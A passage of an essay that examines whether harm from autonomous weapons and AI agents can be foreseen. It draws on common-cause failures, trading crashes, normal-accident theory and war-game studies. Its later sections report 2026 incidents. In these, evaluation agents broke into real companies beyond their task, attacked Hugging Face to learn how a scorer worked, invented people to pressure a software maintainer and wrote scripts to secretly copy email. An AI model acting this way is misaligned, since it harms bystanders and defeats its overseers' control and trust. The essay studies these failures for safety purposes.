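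Armies could also report their errors, as car companies report crashes. American rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers the mileage for its driverless cars. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies without their mileage. For an error rate to be calculated, an army would have to report how many civilian vehicles its weapons detected as well as how many they hit. It could give the figures to outside inspectors if it did not want to publish them. The count of hits would still be less complete than the count of car crashes, because a crash in Phoenix usually leaves witnesses and a damaged car to examine, while a strike may happen where no investigator can go.

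### Evidence that would settle the question

In the most direct test, developers would freeze the software, predict a range for its false-positive rate and list the kinds of failure they expect. Independent testers would then fly it on an unarmed aircraft over real traffic in places the developers had not seen. The testers would also hire a hostile team and pay it for every civilian vehicle it got the software to mark as a target.

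If the measured rates stayed within the predicted ranges at site after site, even against the hostile team, it would be hard to argue that nobody can estimate the harm. If the rates were often ten times higher than predicted, or most of the failures were missing from the list, supporters of the weapon could no longer rely on its test results.

Testers can also estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. Under a formula developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 30,000 trials reveal 12 kinds of failure, and 6 of them occurred only once, the chance is about 6 in 30,000, or 1 in 5,000. If every kind had occurred many times, the estimate would be close to zero. The formula assumes that conditions stay the same, so testers would have to recalculate the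 estimate at each new site and check whether it rises sharply.

The predictions would also have to be narrow enough to use. A developer who forecasts a false-positive rate between 0 and 5 percent will seldom be wrong, but within that range the drones in the district could strike anywhere from no civilian vehicles to 500.

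## Whether many copies fail together before anyone can act

A commander cannot tell from an error rate whether the errors will come one at a time or all at once. Soldiers' mistakes tend to be scattered, because no two crews see, think or tire in quite the same way. But copies of a weapon run the same software, so they all share any flaw in it.

### A thousand crews and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 crews each have a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target during an operation, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far results usually differ from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.

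In a second case, 1,000 copies of an autonomous weapon replace the crews. There is a 1 percent chance that they share a fault that makes every copy attack the wrong target, and otherwise they make no mistakes. The average is still 10 mistaken attacks, but the actual number is always either 0 or 1,000.

| | 1,000 independent crews | 1,000 copies with one possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 10 | 10 |
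| Usual result | 7 to 13 | 0 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 30 | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

When a single fault makes many copies fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A thousand wrong attacks in an afternoon could fill every hospital in a region or bring a neighbouring country into the war, which ten scattered ones probably would not. The difference between copies failing together and crews making scattered mistakes therefore matters, unless an army repeats the operation thousands of times and cares only about the total. Crews' mistakes also show up in nearly every operation, so officers can study them and retrain people, while the copies usually give no warning.

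Real weapons would fall between these extremes. Engineers who assess nuclear plants call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. If that share were 10 percent here, the copies would make about 9 mistakes in almost every operation, but 1,000 in one operation out of 1,000. An army that had seen about 9 mistakes in every operation so far would think it knew what to expect from the weapon.

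Copies that share a flaw fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once. In 2007, onboard computers failed on eight American F-22 fighters during the same flight because their software could not handle crossing the international date line. Drones that mistake tarpaulin-covered trucks for military ones would make the error at different times, as they came across such trucks, and somebody might notice after the first few strikes. The greater worry is a trigger that reaches every copy at once, such as a date, a false satellite signal or a software update. An enemy who discovers a weakness can also order all of its units to exploit it at the same time.

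### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

The defence analyst Paul Scharre centred his case for caution on this risk. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) considers a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do between going wrong and being stopped by a person, and leaves law and ethics aside. Damage potential depends on the weapon's warhead, range, number of munitions and rate of fire, and on how soon someone can intervene.

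He compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Two exist and two are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Time in the air | Wrong strikes before anyone can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person, for each strike | Hours | One |
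| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy in the air |
| Drone that acts alone (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

If the software mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, the error is the same whether or not a person oversees the drone, but a drone that acts alone can repeat it until its missiles run out. Scharre adds that, when estimating possible harm, an army has to count every weapon of the same type in use, because a software flaw in one is probably in the others. By contrast, he thinks thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

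A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

*Wrong strikes = copies × wrong strikes per copy per hour × hours until someone stops them*

Suppose 500 drones carry four missiles each, and a fault makes each drone strike a wrong target every half hour. If the army stops them all after ten minutes, they make about 167 wrong strikes. If it takes an hour, they make 1,000. After two hours, they have made 2,000 and have no missiles left.

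This weakens the argument that users can bound the harm by limiting each weapon. Carrying only four missiles limits the damage one faulty drone can do, but the fleet still carries 2,000 missiles. The limits have to cover the fleet as well, and the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the scale of autonomous operations, along with their duration and area.

Armies also have reason to worry about this, because a fault could turn the weapons on their own troops. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says the risk of friendly fire at a speed people cannot match gives armies an incentive to keep humans in the decision chain. That incentive is weaker when the likely victims are civilians on the other side.

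### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

No army has reported a mass failure of autonomous weapons, so the best evidence on how fast such a failure could happen comes from finance. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, explains how the failure happened. Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old program on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that the old program used to detect when an order was complete, and never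 retested the program.

When the market opened, Knight's eighth server kept buying and selling without detecting that it had finished. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. The firm's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The staff then spread the fault from one server to all eight while trying to fix it. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program there too.

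Knight's software was not AI, and its failure was foreseeable. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a second person to check the installation could have prevented it. The case supports Scharre's point about speed, but not the claim that nobody could have known. Automatically halting trading when the firm's total exposure reached a set limit would also have stopped most of the damage, whatever the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders.

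### When automated systems react to each other

Two systems can each work as designed and still cause trouble together. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two online booksellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other's set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds, and the textbook reached about $23.7 million before somebody intervened.

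Neither rule is dangerous alone, and testing either program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. The danger arises when the product of the two numbers is above 1. Suppose one army's drones answer each incoming shot with an average of 0.9 shots, and the other army's answer with 1.3. The product is 1.17, so an accidental shot can grow into a battle. If the second army had chosen 1.0, the exchange would die out. Each army knows only its own number and has good reason to hide it.

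Something similar happened on American markets on 6 May 2010. Share prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe when one firm set a program to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the futures regulator, put their value at more than $4 billion. According to the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the firm set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

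Fast-trading programs bought many of the contracts, ran short of other buyers and began reselling them to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The contracts lost more than 5 percent of their value in four and a half minutes, according to excerpts from the official report published by Mother Jones (2010). By then the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion.

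The fall spread to ordinary shares within minutes, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments before. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the contracts, and prices then steadied and began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, a remedy that isn't available after a missile strike.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market that day, while Scharre cites independent research that points to a combination of factors. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can make a fall much worse, but weaker evidence that they can start one.

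Scharre fears a "flash war" in which opposing weapons escalate a clash before either government understands what is happening. The comparison with automated trading has limits, because drones need time to fly into position before they can shoot. But nobody can halt both sides of a war the way a regulator can halt trading on a market.

Swarms create the same problem within a single force. Army ants follow the scent of the ants ahead of them, and if the trail loops back on itself, they can march in a circle until they die. Every ant follows its rule correctly, and watching one ant would not reveal the danger. Drones that pass targets to their neighbours could likewise spread one drone's mistake through the group.

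Requiring two drones to agree before either fires is a safeguard only if they make different mistakes. If each independently misjudges 0.1 percent of civilian trucks, both will misjudge one truck in a million. That could rise to nearly one in a thousand if the drones run the same network and see the truck from similar angles.

AI agents can also pass errors to each other. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues planted faulty agents in small teams of language models. Teams lost less performance when one agent oversaw others that also talked to each other than when the agents worked in a chain or as equals. This suggests that a team's structure can limit the damage from a faulty agent, at least when the other agents are sound. The result is less reassuring for cases where most of the group goes wrong, as when about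 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He looked for two properties, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake rarely becomes a catastrophe.

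Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

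Each of these faults was ordinary, and an engineer could have prevented any of them. Perrow argued that nobody could list every combination of such faults in advance. The relief valve was itself a safety device, which shows that adding safeguards can add new ways to fail. Scharre applies this to weapons and concludes that a complex weapon will eventually fail in a way its designers missed, and that in war an enemy will try to cause such failures.

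The theory is hard to refute, because if a system has run for 30 years without a disaster, its supporters can say it has not run long enough. The theory also gives no accident rate, so an army that accepted it would still not know whether to expect a mass failure in two years or in two hundred.

Researchers at Berkeley gave the best-known reply after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had run dangerous operations for years with few accidents. They called these "high-reliability organisations". The staff train constantly, assume something is about to go wrong, and investigate near misses as though they were accidents.

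The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is strong evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It started the programme after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963. From then until 2003, it lost only one more submarine, the USS *Scorpion*, which had not been certified under the programme.

In October 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask what else could send out bad orders. Ten months later, it lost far more.

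Scharre doubts that armies could copy SUBSAFE for autonomous weapons, because the submarine service is a small and unusual community and many countries would have to meet the same standard. Near misses with autonomous weapons are also harder to learn from, because no witness knows when a loitering munition has nearly hit a bus, whereas the crew of a submarine that nearly sank can explain what went wrong. Reliable organisations also depend on experienced people who can improvise in an emergency, and no such person is involved at the moment an autonomous weapon strikes.

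### People fail together too

Human errors are not fully independent either. If headquarters wrongly tells 1,000 crews that the enemy drives white pickup trucks, many will attack white pickup trucks. In 2003, several governments sent armies into Iraq in the mistaken belief that it had weapons of mass destruction. The comparison with 1,000 independent crews therefore understates how likely people are to fail together.

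Human crews given the same bad order can also fail together, but they are less likely to do so than autonomous weapons, because the people who receive the order may doubt it. Some crews will see children in the back of a pickup and hold their fire, and a few may report that the intelligence looks wrong. Autonomous weapons would act on the same bad intelligence, because the same officers would write it into the target profile, and any flaw in the software would cause further errors.

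A better reply is that copies can be corrected together. An army may need months to retrain 1,000 crews but can send new software to 1,000 drones overnight. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about social media in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They write that a company can undo a change to its recommendations for every user within minutes, but that users see the recommendations almost as soon as the software ranks them, so some harm comes before the correction.

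The channel that delivers corrections is one of the few things that can reach every copy at once, so it can spread a fault as fast as a correction. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Many could not download the correction because they would no longer start, so people had to repair them one by one. A munition that is out of radio range cannot receive a correction either.

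Buying software from several suppliers may be less effective than it seems at keeping an army's weapons from all sharing the same flaws. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Nobody has published a similar comparison for targeting software, but suppliers who train on similar pictures of trucks may well produce software that makes similar mistakes.

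On present evidence, the risk that many copies will fail together is the best reason to think that harm from autonomous systems is distinct, but it does little to show that the harm is unforeseeable. Engineers have planned for common-cause failures for decades, and an army that deploys thousands of identical weapons can expect them to share flaws, even if it cannot identify those flaws in advance.

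### How to measure the pattern

Testers could show the same several thousand scenes to many human crews and to weapons from several suppliers, and record which scenes each gets wrong. If the crews' mistakes coincided as often as the machines' did, the argument that human crews are less likely to fail together because they differ from one another would be wrong. The testers should vary the angle, light and weather for each copy of a weapon, because copies running the same software will always make the same mistakes when given the same pictures.

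Armies could also look for clustering in their records of mistaken strikes. If errors are independent, the variance of the count (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the average is about 1. This ratio is 0.99 for the 1,000 crews in the example and 990 for the copies with one shared fault. A ratio of 5 or 10 for human units would show that bad orders and bad intelligence already make people fail in groups. A low ratio for machines would be less reassuring, because a rare shared fault might not have occurred yet.

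An army could test whether its staff would act in time by secretly planting a fault in a fleet of unarmed drones and measuring how long the staff took to notice it and ground every drone. If the armed version would take two hours to use up its missiles, staff who needed four minutes could prevent most of the harm, but staff who needed three hours would be too late to prevent any of it.

Interactions are the hardest part to test, because testing them requires both sides' software. Allies could run their systems against each other in simulation, and rivals might agree to let a neutral laboratory run theirs. Without such arrangements, each army can test only against its guess about the enemy's software, and the enemy has a strong incentive to mislead it.

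## Whether AI agents given a goal do harm nobody asked for

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it can do damage in ways that look nothing like the last case, whereas munitions that share a fault all fail in the same way. The person who sets the agent's goal usually says what it should achieve but very little about what it should leave alone.

### Goals that leave things out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and his colleagues imagined a robot whose job is to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, and the fastest route runs through the vase, it will knock the vase over to save even a second, because keeping the vase intact adds nothing to its reward.

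Amodei and colleagues called this kind of damage a negative side effect. The designer can penalize the robot for breaking vases, but the room may also contain a lamp, a cat and a child, and the designer has to anticipate each of them. The list gets longer as the machine becomes more capable, since an agent that can write code and log in to other machines can harm more things than a robot on wheels can.

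### A penalty for changing too much

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed a way to avoid writing the list in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer put flowers in it, so the robot loses some reward even though nobody mentioned vases. In its simplest form, the formula is:

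*Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The designer picks N other goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* and then worked only on that goal, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is how well it could do if it first did nothing for one step. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent is also penalized for acquiring new powers.

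Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server. It can slowly delete duplicate files or quickly wipe an archive. The two other goals are rebuilding last year's accounts and drawing a sales chart. All the figures are invented.

| | Do nothing | Delete duplicates | Wipe the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for freeing space | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Ability to rebuild the accounts | 9 | 9 | 0 |
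| Ability to draw the chart | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Average change compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Adjusted reward if λ = 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The penalty makes the agent delete the duplicates instead of wiping the archive, although nobody told it that the archive mattered. The designer still has to choose a suitable λ, because the agent wipes the archive if λ is below about 0.29 and does nothing if λ is above 16.

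Turner and colleagues found that this worked in small grid-based games even when they generated the other goals at random. Later that year, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got good results using only one random goal in a larger game.

The method has serious gaps, however. It misses harm that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. An agent that copies a customer's medical file to a public web page can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty is close to zero. The formula also treats doing nothing as safe. In a car at motorway speed, doing nothing means leaving the road, and the formula would penalise steering because the result is so different from a crash. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) describes another loophole, in which an agent builds a second system to do the damage and keeps its own abilities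 roughly as they were.

There is also a practical obstacle, because today's agents are language models and nobody can calculate how well one could pursue a range of other goals on a real company network. Developers rely instead on training, written instructions and limits on access.

Unlike the robot with the box, language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, which makes it fairly clear that people don't want their vases broken. It was reasonable to hope that the models would use this knowledge to fill in whatever a goal left out.

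### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, on machines that should have had no connection to the internet or to each other. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment.

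OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system, and some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

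Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

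Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already found a way to work out the hidden text without solving them. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the text, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

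OpenAI's figures also suggest that the impossible tasks contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The goal rewarded a passing score and did not specify when to give up.

Up to this point, the case resembles the one about the vase. An engineer at Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the robot with the box does not know that anyone values the vase, whereas some of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong. One agent described it as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then dismissed this concern because of the goal. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that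 more than 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

This differs from the problem Turner and colleagues set out to solve. The information missing from the goal was available to the agents, but it had too little influence on what they did. In response, OpenAI is expanding its use in training of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken.

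### Other agents, other victims

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment had left the machines connected.

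In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package meant to trap a fictional firm. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The harm to the company was strictly collateral, since the model had not known the company existed.

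In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

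Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The maintainer's case is at odds with Samuel's assurance to Wiener that a machine "is not a genie".

One case involved an agent that nobody had told to hack. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the murders. The tip went no further because it was marked as spam.

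The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that India's computer emergency agency issued a warning in October after AI developers disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached live systems in India. The agents had accessed business records that included personal data. An official described the damage as relatively limited, but none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusion.

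### How much of this was human error

People made mistakes in most of these cases. Anthropic's test machines had a connection they should not have had. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have had no solution and did not run its usual monitors. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. One view is therefore that the incidents were ordinary engineering failures that engineers can fix. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims depart from its developers' intentions.

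Good evidence supports this reply. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT service, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies were judging their own products, but it is plausible that these measures reduce such behaviour. The evidence also supports the position that restricting use can limit the harm.

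But the errors explain how the agents got access to real systems better than they explain what the agents did there. A human security tester who discovered that the practice network led to a real company would normally stop and call someone. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Associated Press reported in October that Anthropic had later reviewed the AISI case and found it very hard to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack, even after telling the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

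People often misconfigure computers, so an agent that is safe only when every connection, prompt and permission is correct will regularly cause harm. Calling each case a configuration error will not make the next one less likely. A fail-safe design would keep the agent safe despite such mistakes, just as a lift is designed to stop if its cable breaks.

It is too early to say whether newer models are better. In Anthropic's incidents, only the most recent of the three models stopped, but the company warns against drawing conclusions from a few isolated cases. In September, OpenAI delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour.

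### What people could have known

The incidents look quite different at each grade of ignorance.

Researchers already knew about this kind of failure. Ten years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had described side effects and reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's account of the attack includes a picture from an old boat-racing game in which a program went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

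Nobody knew how often AI agents given a goal do harm nobody asked for. Anthropic found 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. Based on Anthropic's rate, one would have expected no incidents in AISI's test. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins and AISI also counted failed attempts. Much of the gap probably comes from the conditions, since AISI used one hard task with open internet access. The model mattered too. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

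No one is known to have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together to attack a company for clues about a scorer. AISI, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, wrote that it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of what its agents did.

Developers sometimes cannot explain an agent's action even afterwards. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

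Even so, OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face in outline, and it had specific signs as well as general warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and OpenAI restarted the tests a few days later. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

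California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it does not suggest that nobody could have foreseen the risk. No court has ruled on the claims.

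The people who ran the agents could have foreseen the attack in outline, but it came as a complete surprise to Hugging Face. The company had no access to OpenAI's test logs and no reason to expect another company's test to lead to an attack. Its chief executive told CBS that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented".

### Language models in simulated wars

No army is known to have let a language model choose and strike targets by itself in a real war, so researchers have used simulations to study what such a model might do.

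*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential series of simulations. In each one, a single model controlled eight fictional nations that interacted over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose from actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when there was no initial crisis. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

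Those models are now long out of date, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing. Some of the escalation came from the design of the game, because Payne's rules included accidents that made an action more severe than the player had chosen.

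The study closest to the subject of collateral harm is Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which adapted the method of Rivera and colleagues to measure strikes on civilians. In each simulation, six nations fought an air conflict over 14 turns, with three actions per turn from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, divided equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

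| Model | Average civilian strikes per simulation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 |

Depending on the model, between 17 and 67 percent of simulations included at least one strike on a purely civilian target. Only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically clear, and the region made no clear difference. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Drinkall roughly estimated the casualties for each type of civilian or dual-use target from past attacks, and the average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

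Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices. If the models had chosen at random, about 42 of these would have been strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose such strikes only about a twelfth as often. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough to be trusted with weapons.

A simulation like this cannot show how often a real system would attack civilians. The list of actions included "refugee camp" as a target, an option no lawful military staff would offer. Nobody in the simulation could question or refuse an order, whereas people could in the decision-support systems that armies use today. Drinkall also cautions that the results do not predict how versions of the models adapted for military use would behave, and that the casualty figures are useful only for comparing models.

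Most of these studies also lack a human baseline. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provided one by having 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on details of the scenario. People behave differently in games than in real wars, so the comparison does not show what either group would do with real weapons.

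The usual objection to such studies is that a model may treat the scenario as fiction and behave better when lives are at stake. The incidents of 2026 make this less reassuring, because a model that fires freely in games is dangerous if it cannot tell a game from reality. Claude attacked real companies because it took them for part of an exercise, and Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the real internet but then reasoned its way out of that conclusion.

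### Tests that could settle it

Testers could build a sealed copy of a small part of the internet that contains a target company and several bystanders, and give many agents the same goal. Only half of the tasks would be solvable. Half of the prompts would state which systems were off limits, and the rest would omit this, as real instructions often do. The testers would count the runs in which an agent entered or damaged a bystander's systems, and would give the same tasks to human security professionals.

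If the harm almost disappeared when the task was solvable and the limits were clear, those who blame human error would be largely right. If agents still attacked bystanders under those conditions and the professionals did not, the problem would lie in the agents, and better instructions would not be enough to fix it.

By the rule of three, testers would need about 70,000 runs without an incident, for each combination of conditions, to show that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 23,500 runs. Anthropic's review of twice that number suggests that this is feasible for software. It is harder to make the bystanders so convincing that no model recognises the test, so testers would also have to compare the results with logs from ordinary use.

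Agent developers, like weapons makers, should list in advance the kinds of failure they expect. If each new model then caused harm that nobody had listed, this would be strong evidence that some of the harm cannot be foreseen.

Better incident reports would help in the meantime. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Like a count of driverless car crashes, that figure means little to outsiders unless they also know how many runs there were, which safeguards were on and what the agents were allowed to do.

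## Whether human supervisors catch errors nobody foresaw

A supervisor can stop an error without having predicted it. The reviewer in Wood and Rebera's example only had to see that the man on the video had no weapon. If supervisors could reliably catch such errors in battle, foreseeing them would matter much less.

### What it takes to stop a machine

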